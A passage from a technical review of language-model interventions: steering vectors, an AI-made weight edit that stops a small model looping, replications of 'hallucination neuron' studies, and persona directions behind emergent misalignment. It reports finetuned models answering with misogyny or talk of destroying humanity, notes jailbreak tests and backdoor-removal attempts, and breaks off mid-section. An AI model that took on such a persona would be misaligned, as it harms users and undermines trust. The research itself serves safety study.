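The contrast between Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3.5 9B could come from the models or from how the experimenters steered them. Nguyen and colleagues chose each steering layer with a probe that fitted its training data perfectly but often did poorly on new data, so some vectors may have gone into unsuitable layers. They also scaled every vector to the same length, 5 in the main results. Residual streams differ in length between models, so a length of 5 may be a moderate dose in one model and a negligible dose in another by Liu's measure. Qwen did show a small gain of 4 points on GPQA at a length of 7.5. In Gemma-3 12B, the effect on GPQA stayed at about 7 points for lengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so we can't tell from these results where the effect begins or levels off.

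There may also have been less cue influence to disclose in Qwen's MMLU responses. The Stanford cue lowered Qwen's accuracy from 94% to 89%, and Gemma-3 12B's from 81% to 65%.

Within a model, the effect of steering depended far more on the test questions than on the vector. Nguyen and colleagues applied vectors built for one cue or dataset to the others. The effect correlated strongly with how well the test cue or dataset's own vector worked there (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), and hardly at all with how well the transferred vector had worked on the cue or dataset it was built for (0.11 and 0.22). The high correlations are inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions, and they fell to 0.41 and 0.75 when measured on separate halves. Four methods of building the vector, two of which used optimisation, also gave similar results. These findings agree with Tan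 and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mainly on the dataset, but it evidently also depends on the model, since steering worked on the same MMLU questions in one model and not in the other two.

Across the four GPQA cues, how accurately a probe could detect that a model would mention the cue had no relation to how well steering worked. Braun and colleagues found that d′ predicted steering success, but d′ measures separation along the steering vector, while a probe can use any direction. This is also a weak test, because there were only four cues per model and the probes were heavily overfitted.

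Results on other behaviours are more uniform. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that vectors trained by optimisation matched and sometimes beat full finetuning on mathematics in four base models. Training could change those vectors in any way that raised the score, whereas CAA uses only the average difference in activations between two sets of texts.

### A weight edit that amounts to steering

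In November 2026, a contrastive direction produced one of the largest effects of any intervention discussed so far. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

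The small model's main problem was that, on 93% of the problems, it repeated the same few lines of reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's solution from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a "loop direction", u, by much the same method as CAA.

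Astra then edited the write directions of 64 neurons in each of two layers, 15 and 19. For a neuron with write direction wᵢ, the edit is

wᵢ′ = wᵢ − α(u·wᵢ)u

With α = 1, this removes the component of wᵢ along u. Astra used α = 6, which multiplies that component by −5, so a neuron that pushed the stream towards looping now pushes it away five times as hard.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that this is activation steering by another name. Multiplying each changed write direction by the neuron's activation aᵢ and adding up gives the edit's effect on the stream within a layer:

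h′ = h − α [Σ aᵢ(u·wᵢ)] u

Astra's edit always pushes along u. The sum in brackets is the amount that the 64 neurons would have written along u on that token, so the strength of the push depends linearly on the current activations, whereas CAA adds the same vector on every token. If the neurons would have written 0.2 along u, Astra's edit subtracts 1.2, and if they would have written nothing, it subtracts nothing. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight updates and activation interventions are equivalent more generally, to a first approximation.

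Wang and colleagues improved the edit by keeping the direction but training a "sensing vector" to set how strongly it was applied. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. The advantage was smaller in Barry's experiments, where the model scored 47.8% on MATH-500 with a direction from its own looping and productive text and 51.7% with Astra's direction.

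Wang and colleagues object to the description of this as "native" weight editing, and Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, makes a similar complaint. Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems and texts. For control, it matters more that it used those runs to try different doses and a random direction. Barry gives the accuracies on batches of training problems:

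| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Removing the loop direction's contribution reduced looping a great deal, which suggests that it helps to keep the loops going. Reversing the contribution reduced looping further. The random direction had little effect, although Astra tried only one.

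### How far the edit's success goes

Others have repeated the test on the published weights. Barry measured 50.9% on MATH-500, and Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured 52.1%, counting only finished answers. Repeating the search for an edit is less reliable. According to *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (2026), a later study by Hu and colleagues found substantial variation between editing runs on two Qwen models. Astra also failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, at mathematics.

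With its thinking mode switched off, the unedited Qwen model scores 41.0% on MATH-500, so most of the edit's improvement from 7.9% comes from restoring an ability that the loops had blocked. Syed also found that the edited model typically took 23,000 tokens to answer, and that its accuracy was only 6.7% when answers had to finish within 4,096.

Astra's control point is not the only one. Syed trained a small set of weights in the first three layers on the model's own correct answers. These weights multiply four activations that hardly vary, so changing them adds nearly the same vector on every token. Syed tested this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead. On 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the trained weights and 11.5% with neither. Fixed vectors added in different layers from Astra's, and in a nearly unrelated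 direction, can therefore stop the loops too.

With a bigger edit, the choice of weights matters little. Training the 139,750 weights with the largest gradients gave an accuracy of 45.5%, and training the same number of random weights gave 43.4%. Training 1,398 random weights gave only 16.3%, close to the unedited model's 15.4%. Astra edited about 131,000 weights without training them, so the comparison is loose, but an edit of that size is not by itself evidence that a behaviour depends on a few particular weights.

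The strength of Astra's edit also depends less on activations than the formula might suggest. Syed found that the 64 neurons write 40–56% more along u when the model loops than when it finishes. The edit therefore pushes only about one and a half times as hard on looping text as on text that finishes, and it still pushes a good deal on text that doesn't need it.

The two kinds of edit fail differently. Astra's lets the model reason for longer, and 77% of the answers it finishes are right, but a third never finish. With Syed's 1,398-weight edit, the model finishes 88% of its answers and gets 52% of those right. Syed then added the 139,750-weight edit to Astra's at several strengths:

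| Strength of Syed's edit | Accuracy | Answers that hit the token limit | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Astra's edit alone) | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| ¼ | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |
| ½ | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
| 1 | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |

At half strength, the combination beat Astra's edit by 10 points and Syed's half-strength edit by more than 15. At full strength, nearly every answer finished, but the median length was 1,068 tokens and the gain in accuracy disappeared.

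## Hallucination neurons: the original result and the attempts to repeat it

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were fact. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when this will happen, and that scaling those neurons changes how readily the model goes along with a user. Other researchers have since replicated the prediction result and, in one model, part of the scaling result. But nobody has shown convincingly that scaling these neurons makes a model hallucinate less, and the original scaling experiments measured compliance with the user instead.

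### How a classifier chose the neurons

Gao and colleagues studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, randomly sampling ten responses to each question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the answer, such as a name or a date.

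For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to everything its MLP block adds to the residual stream:

shareᵢ = |aᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖ / ‖o‖

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, wᵢ its write direction and o the block's whole output. A logistic regression then gave each neuron a weight θᵢ and used the weighted sum of shares to predict whether a piece of text was a hallucinated answer. Correct answers and the words around the answers served as counterexamples, so that the classifier would not simply pick neurons that are active on any text. Training minimised

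prediction error + λ Σ |θᵢ|

The second term, called an L1 penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues used the name "H-neurons" for the neurons with positive weights. They found about 35 among the 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, and about 9 among the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B.

On new TriviaQA questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. They also did well on biomedical questions (66% to 76%). On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, accuracy reached 97% in the largest model but was only 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, below the 51% for random neurons.

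The share measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction. Two neurons that push the answer in opposite directions get the same score if their contributions are the same size. The classifier therefore finds neurons that are especially active when the model is wrong, regardless of how they affect the answer.

### What scaling the neurons changed

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four tests:

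- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, for example about a cat's feathers, and counts how often the model plays along.
- FaithEval gives the model a passage with false claims and counts how often it answers from the passage.
- The sycophancy test tells the model that its correct answer seems wrong and counts how often it switches to an incorrect one.
- The jailbreak test wraps harmful requests in text designed to get past a model's safety training and counts harmful answers.

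They grouped these behaviours as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. Over-compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. On average, it rose by about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models (about 9 points over the whole range) and 2.4 in the three larger ones (about 7 points). The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell.

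None of the four tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong. FalseQA comes closest, since a model that describes a cat's feathers is making something up. FaithEval is the most doubtful, because Gao and colleagues prompt the model to answer from the passage, and a model that does so is following instructions. They did check TriviaQA performance with the H-neurons suppressed, but used it to tune λ so that the selected set would leave out neurons the model needs.

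Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a comparison only for the classifiers. They describe no experiment that scales random neurons, so their curves can't show whether the choice of neurons mattered. They also cautioned that simple suppression or amplification "proves insufficient" for control.

### Which follow-ups repeat the experiment

A follow-up can fail to reproduce this result for several reasons. It may measure a different outcome, in which case a null result doesn't contradict the original. Its classifier may select different neurons, which would show that the H-neurons aren't unique, but wouldn't show that scaling them has no effect. The effect may also be absent, but establishing that requires selecting neurons in the same way and measuring the same behaviour.

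Five follow-up studies ran their own interventions. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, part of an informal online project, followed the original most closely. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) selected neurons in much the same way but measured wrong answers. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied medical questions, and *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studied invented references.

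| Study | Selection of neurons | Outcome of the intervention | Random control for the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* | as in the original | over-compliance | yes |
| Cavus and colleagues | nearly as in the original | accuracy on factual questions | yes |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | nearly as in the original | wrong answers in six domains | yes |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | largest contributions in one layer | correct medical answers | yes |
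| Chen and colleagues | a more stable method, separately for each part of a reference | correct references | for suppression only |

Only the informal project is a true replication of the scaling result. Cavus and colleagues, and Vaddi and Vaddi, replicated the classifier and then tested a new claim about control. The other two studies are related experiments that would be informative even if the original were entirely correct.

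### A repeat on Gemma

The project used Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models in the original study. Its classifier selected 38 neurons and was right on 76.5% of 780 questions outside its training data. Gao and colleagues had reported 76.9% for the same model.

For FaithEval, the project told the model to trust its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with it, which makes following the passage a clearer fault. With this instruction, raising the scaling factor from 1 to 3 increased compliance by 4.5 points, to 70.5%. Over the range from 0 to 3, the slope was 2.09 points per unit, compared with 0.02 for random sets of 38 neurons. FalseQA gave a slope of 1.62, and random neurons again had no visible effect. According to *Progress*, one of the project's weekly reports, the project used eight random sets for FaithEval and three for FalseQA. The original study lacked these controls, which make it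 unlikely that disturbing any few dozen neurons would produce the effect.

However, 862 of the 1,000 FaithEval questions got the same verdict at every scaling factor. On about two-thirds of the other 138, the model went from resisting the passage to following it, and on almost a quarter it went the other way. An average slope can hide such opposite effects, as it did with the steering vectors that Braun and colleagues tested.

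The scoring also affected the results. Under the standard FaithEval prompt, which asks for the text of the answer, compliance seemed to fall as the factor rose. The scoring program searched for an option letter, and the number of responses it couldn't parse grew from 9 to 150. Reading those responses properly raised the compliance rate at a factor of 3 from 63.6% to 72.1%.

The jailbreak result held up less well. Gao and colleagues had cut responses off at 256 tokens. When the project allowed 5,000, the result depended on the grading scheme. Harmful answers rose by 2.30 points per unit under one scheme and by 0.46 under another (confidence interval −1.46 to 2.41), although more answers complied in substance under the second scheme. The project had only one random set for comparison in this test.

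### Scaling and wrong answers

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled H-neurons in three models and counted wrong answers on 200 questions in each of six domains, from general knowledge to law and computer code. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. Scaling random neurons had no effect either. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are a sign of hallucination but not a means of controlling it, and they point out that the original study measured over-compliance rather than hallucination.

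Cavus and colleagues reported a significant effect. They set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations, using 500 questions and five random seeds. For the random control, they seem to have suppressed the same number of neurons from the same layers.

| Accuracy | Selected neurons at zero | Unchanged | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
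| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ (biomedical) | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 points. If they caused wrong answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy slightly, and one would expect small drops in both cases from a small general disturbance to the model.

The random column weakens the result further. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the 0.9-point effect that Cavus and colleagues count as significant. Their significance test compares suppression only with the unaltered model, so it can't support their conclusion that the effect goes beyond the random baseline. The 0.9-point effect is also only four or five questions in 500. It can reach their p-value of 0.026 only if nearly every changed answer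 went the same way or if the test pools the five seeds, and pooling repeated answers to the same questions would overstate the evidence.

Accuracy and hallucination could both fall if the model guesses less, because it would say "I don't know" more often and lose its lucky guesses. Gao and colleagues' account of over-compliance predicts this. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so their accuracy figures can't distinguish a model that has become more careful from one that has become slightly worse. Testing the idea would require counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

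Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers by steering. In seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, they found the direction that separates hallucinated from correct TriviaQA answers. They then added or subtracted it at one layer, just before the model began to answer, using three strengths each way. No wrong answer became correct in any model at any strength. An intervention that changed many answers should have corrected a few by luck, so this one may have changed very little. Steering at more positions or in several layers might work better.

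An intervention that changes a model's answers can make them worse. *Detection Is Not Enough*, the overview of the informal Gemma project, describes a test of inference-time intervention, an established method for steering a model towards truthful answers. The method lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on 500 new TriviaQA questions. In 30 of the 43 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model gave something similar to the right answer, such as another film or person.

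### Medical questions and the size of the signal

Vankadaru and colleagues trained a probe on one layer at a time in three medical models and one general one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where chance is 0.5. The probes reached 0.77 to 0.86, and probes that used only 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well. Selecting the neurons carefully helped only when a probe used fewer than about 50. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is spread widely and redundantly across the layer.

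The probes may have scored well partly by recognising which dataset a question came from, because the study pooled four sets of medical questions on which the models had very different error rates. BioMistral, for example, hallucinated on 61% of the questions in one exam dataset but on 4.5% of those in an automatically generated one. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a detector that uses only the dataset's identity, calculated from the published error counts.

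| Model | Probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, nearly all of the score could come from recognising the dataset, because their detectors reached only 0.58 to 0.61 within the two exam datasets. Almost any set of a few hundred neurons can probably tell an exam question from one about a research abstract, which would explain why random sets did so well. Recognising the dataset can't explain Llama's score, because its detectors still reached 0.86 and 0.79 within the exam datasets.

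Vankadaru and colleagues steered the neurons with the largest contributions in the best layer, and also tried two directions fitted to the whole layer. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference of 0.004 had a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.010, so the selected neurons could have a small advantage, but not a useful one. Stronger steering didn't help, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests were unlikely to detect one because they included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

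### Detectors that work on one kind of question

If the H-neurons carried a general signal of hallucination, a classifier trained on one domain should work on others. For each of five models, Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate classifier on each of six domains and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Transfer was best between law and science (about 0.7 in either direction) and close to chance between code and the other domains.

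The domains differ in task as well as subject. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the code task is to spot security flaws, and the moral task is to judge whether an action is acceptable. A wrong verdict in any of them counts as a hallucination, which is broader than the usual meaning of the word. Some classifiers were also reliably wrong outside their own domain: one trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions in Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons that signal an error in one domain signal a correct answer in another. A simpler possibility is that these classifiers partly detect the verdict itself. If a model's mistakes are mostly "yes" in one task and mostly "no" in another, a classifier that detects "yes" will do well on the first and worse than chance on the second.

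The classifiers transfer better between sets of factual questions. Gao and colleagues' classifiers, trained on TriviaQA, also worked on biomedical questions. In Cavus and colleagues' experiments, all six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine) scored above chance, from 0.63 to 0.87. So the signal seems to extend to factual questions on other subjects, but not to every task on which a model can be wrong.

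### Why a sparse classifier picks arbitrary neurons

Suppose two neurons always have the same share x, and the classifier predicts hallucination best when its score is 2x. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) all give that score. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in all three cases, so it doesn't favour any of them.

Now suppose the second neuron's share happens to be 1% larger in the training data. A weight of 1.98 on that neuron alone gives the same score at a slightly lower penalty, so the classifier drops the first neuron. In another sample of questions, the first neuron's share may be 1% larger, and the classifier drops the second. The two classifiers predict equally well, but someone who picks out the neurons with positive weights will report a different "hallucination neuron" each time.

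An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights. It is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the classifier divides the weight between the two neurons. An elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so it still removes most neurons but is more likely to keep correlated ones together.

This ambiguity matters more for an intervention than for prediction. Suppose only the first neuron's write direction affects the answer. The two neurons have identical shares, so the classifier can't be used to identify which one has the effect. If it selects the second, scaling that neuron won't change the answer, and the experimenter may conclude that no neuron controls the behaviour. Even if both neurons affect the answer, silencing one leaves the other's effect in place, as in the toy network with a threshold of one unit.

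### A five-step check

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a sparse classifier has located a behaviour in particular neurons. They applied them to the H-neurons of Gemma 3 4B:

1. Find the unselected neuron that correlates most strongly with each selected one. For 19 of the 22 selected neurons, the correlation was above 0.7.
2. Refit the classifier on resampled training data and compare the selections. The Jaccard overlap averaged 0.45 to 0.69 across the three datasets. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.45 share about six.
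3. Refit with an L2 penalty and compare the top neurons. At most a quarter of the original selection was still among them, and on NQ-Open none was.
4. Scale random neurons from the same layers. These are the interventions on wrong answers described above.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open none.

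The first check needs a baseline. It found close partners for 19 of 22 neurons, but that may not be unusual, since a randomly picked neuron might also have one among almost 350,000 others. The fifth check gives clearer evidence of redundancy. The classifier for NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ although the two datasets' selections had no neuron in common, so very different sets of neurons can pick up much the same signal.

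Four shared neurons out of 348,160 is far more than chance would produce, so the selection isn't completely arbitrary. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and again in MedGemma, a version of Gemma adapted to medicine. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it alone as the next test.

Cavus and colleagues and the informal project both used Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA and the same penalty strength, yet one classifier kept 9 neurons and the other 38. They prepared their data differently, but a unique set of hallucination neurons should stay the same under such small changes, so the discrepancy is further evidence of instability.

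*Neuron 4288*, another page of the informal project, examines the neuron with the largest weight, 65% above the next. The classifier doesn't select this neuron under a stronger penalty, and the neuron falls to fifth place when the penalty is three times weaker and to eleventh when it is ten times weaker. Alone, it predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.590, while another neuron reaches 0.703, and removing it lowers the classifier's accuracy by only one percentage point. A large weight in a sparse classifier is therefore weak evidence of a neuron's importance. With the threefold weaker penalty, the classifier used 219 neurons and was more accurate (80.5%), so the figure of 38 depends on the chosen penalty and is not a count of the neurons involved.

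The project also compared H-neurons with sparse-autoencoder features in the same model. *A broader thesis, built from three anchors, inside one Gemma case study* reports that the features detected hallucination about as well as the neurons (AUROC 0.848 against 0.843), but steering with them had essentially no effect. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found that one feature distinguished things a model knows from things it doesn't (0.814), but steering with it did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. Ablating 200 features together had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random ones. Intervening on a single feature may therefore have too little effect, even where a larger group has some influence.

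### Neurons for invented references

The most positive follow-up studied references to academic papers, which models often invent. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on computer science topics and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) separately, so they measured hallucination directly.

They selected neurons more carefully than Gao and colleagues had. They fitted an elastic net to 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that it selected more than 60% of the time. With shuffled labels, no neuron passed. The method left between 30 neurons for the DOI and 224 for the title, out of 1.77 million. Chen and colleagues then scaled each field's neurons and measured how often that field was correct:

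| Field | Unchanged | Neurons at zero | Neurons at four times normal | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Suppression improved accuracy on titles and authors by more than six points. Title accuracy also fell steadily as the factor rose, from 82.8% at zero to 73.2% at twice the normal activation, and then dropped to 4.7%. These effects would be expected if the neurons promote invention.

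Each condition covered only about 100 references, however, so a gain of six points is about six references. Suppression made venues worse and years slightly worse than in the unaltered model. It beat random ablation in four of five fields, with a p-value of 0.062. The random baseline is puzzling because it lowered the title score by 16 points, while removing similarly small random sets had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's models. The unaltered model is a safer comparison, and suppression clearly improved on it in only two fields.

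Amplification gives larger effects but is harder to interpret. All five fields got worse at four times the normal activation, and the p-value of 0.031 is the lowest this test can give with five fields. But Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons, so the damage may come from how strongly the neurons were amplified rather than which ones. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, although 99% of the responses across the amplification tests still had the required format.

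The interventions were not very specific at lower doses either. Setting the year neurons to zero made years slightly less accurate but raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.2%, almost as much as suppressing the author neurons did. With so few references, changes of this size could be noise, and so could the gains for titles and authors. A larger run on new topics that also suppressed and amplified random neurons for comparison could settle whether changing these neurons gives any control over invented references.

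## Directions for a misaligned persona and for hidden backdoors

The hallucination neurons came from a classifier that predicts wrong answers, and changing them did little to prevent wrong answers. Directions can fail in the same way. In 2026, two teams tested directions they had obtained in very different ways. One halved a model's broad misbehaviour by removing a single direction. The other tried to switch off hidden backdoors with a direction from a well-known backdoor detector, and failed.

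### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then answered some ordinary questions with misogyny or talk of destroying humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this happened in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and 50% of GPT-4.1's.

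Several groups reported in 2025 that a feature or direction underlies this change. In GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a feature for a "misaligned persona", a character that the model could already express before the finetuning. Steering with this feature could make misalignment either more common or less common. Two other groups found similar directions by subtracting one average activation from another.

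Drake and Eberstadt tested such directions in Qwen2.5-32B. They finetuned the model on insecure code or on harmful medical advice, then asked it eight open questions, usually collecting 800 answers. A language model graded the answers. Only coherent answers could count as misaligned, so producing nonsense would lower the measured rate of misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on both the training method and the data. Finetuning the chat model on insecure code made 3.4% of its answers misaligned when only LoRA's added weights were trained, and 0.3% when all the weights were trained. Finetuning it on bad medical advice made more than 20% misaligned with either method.

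The persona direction was the difference between the average residual stream over a model's misaligned answers and the average over its aligned answers. Contrastive activation addition computes its directions in much the same way.

### Moving the direction into another model

Steering a finetuned model with its own persona direction is a limited test of sufficiency, because the finetuning may have trained later layers to respond to that direction. Drake and Eberstadt therefore transferred directions between models that shared only their pretraining. They added a direction from a finetuned chat model to the base model, which has had no chat training, and a direction from a finetuned base model to a chat model that they had finetuned on *secure* code. Each figure in the table comes from 2,000 answers.

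| Model that received the direction | Persona direction | Random direction of equal length | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.6% misaligned | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Chat model finetuned on secure code | 3.4% misaligned | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Repeating the transplant with three newly trained source models gave an average of 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth source model was excluded because it had given only one misaligned answer, too few to define a direction.

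The direction can therefore produce misalignment in a model that never had the harmful finetuning, but in only a few percent of its answers. The dose was also close to the level at which the model's output becomes incoherent. The rates that Drake and Eberstadt give for coherent answers alone imply that only about 72% of the base model's answers and 64% of the chat model's were coherent.

This result may overstate the effect, because the direction came from answers to the same eight questions used to test it. On twenty new questions, the base model gave 6.3% misaligned answers with the direction, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with none. The effect persisted, but the rate was less than double that with a random direction, compared with four times on the original questions.

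Whether a direction is sufficient to cause misaligned answers also depends on the model that receives it. In the ordinary chat model, before any finetuning by Drake and Eberstadt, the insecure-code direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800. They had also built a second direction in that chat model, using an existing persona-vector method that requires no data from misaligned finetunes. At the same strength, this second direction made 11.5% of the chat model's answers misaligned, and it also caused misaligned answers in the two models in the table. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.35 to 0.55. So more than one direction can be sufficient, and a direction that is sufficient in one model may have no effect in a closely related one.

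### Removing the direction

Drake and Eberstadt ran the ablation on a chat model finetuned on bad medical advice. The model gave enough misaligned answers for a decrease in them to be visible.

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own persona direction, in the most effective group of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own persona direction, in all layers | 3.1%, with less coherent text |
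| Random direction | about 22% |
| Persona direction from insecure code | no reduction |
| Independently built persona direction | 27.3% |

The random ablation left the text about as coherent as removing the model's own direction did, so a loss of coherence doesn't explain the fall to 9.8%. The 27.3% figure comes from a separate run, where removing the model's own direction gave 10.1%.

The independently built direction gave a weak null result. Ablating it worked best at the last layer, where no later layer can respond to the change, and ablating it in every layer destroyed the text. Drake and Eberstadt therefore make no claim about whether the direction is necessary.

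No single direction did well on both tests. The insecure-code direction caused misalignment when transplanted, but removing it from the medical model changed nothing. The medical direction accounted for about half of that model's misalignment, but adding it to the base model had a clear effect only at the highest dose. The cosine between the two directions was 0.27 after correction for how activations normally vary. Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a partly shared subspace in which different harmful datasets use largely different directions. This description fits their results better than a single misalignment direction would, though the ablation result comes from only one trained model.

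### "Necessary" when half the behaviour survives

By the strict definition, the medical direction isn't necessary, because the model still gives misaligned answers without it. The probability of necessity (PN) allows for degrees. If the ablation never turned an aligned answer into a misaligned one, then

PN = (21.4 − 9.8) / 21.4 = 0.54

so about half of the misaligned answers would not have occurred without the direction. Without that assumption, PN could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1, since some or all of the remaining 9.8% could be new failures that the ablation caused. The model's answers involved random sampling, so the totals can't show which answers changed.

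A PN of 0.54 is also compatible with quite different mechanisms:

- Half of the misaligned answers may depend entirely on the direction, while the rest arise in some other way.
- The direction may add some support to every misaligned answer, with half of them staying above the threshold when that support is gone.
- The ablation may miss part of the signal, because later layers restore it or because it also lies along other directions, as the state did in Jiang's networks.

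The lower rate after ablation in all layers partly supports the last explanation. But incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so part of the fall may come from ablation making answers incoherent. It is safer to say that the direction contributes to this model's misalignment than that the misalignment requires it.

### Pushing against the direction during training

Removing a persona direction from a finished model can halve its misalignment, but subtracting the direction throughout finetuning can increase it. When Drake and Eberstadt finetuned all the weights on bad medical advice, subtracting the direction raised misalignment from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Subtracting random directions left misalignment at or below its usual level. Each result held in three training runs.

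They attribute this to compensation. Suppose the training data reward a model for moving 2 units along the direction, and the experimenter subtracts 3. The model then has to learn to add 5, and all 5 remain when the experimenter stops subtracting.

By contrast, when Drake and Eberstadt trained with LoRA on insecure code, projecting the direction out during training reduced misalignment to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. They think the difference comes from the training data. In their view, the persona is part of what the model learns from bad medical advice, but only a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it there makes the model learn the task another way.

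However, the two experiments also used different training methods and different interventions. Projection removes the entire component of the model's activations along the direction, so compensating with a larger component would not help the model fit the training data. That alone might explain why only one intervention backfired.

Changing the training text worked better than either. When an added introduction to that text presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that someone had asked for, the finetuned chat model gave no misaligned answers out of 800, down from 4.75%. Two further training runs also gave none.

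### A direction for asking instead of answering

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested whether directions in Llama-3.3-70B were both sufficient and necessary for the same behaviour. The model received 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values developers usually train into models, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. It responded to 42 of them by asking a clarifying question instead of answering, a behaviour Jalal-Kamali calls a derail.

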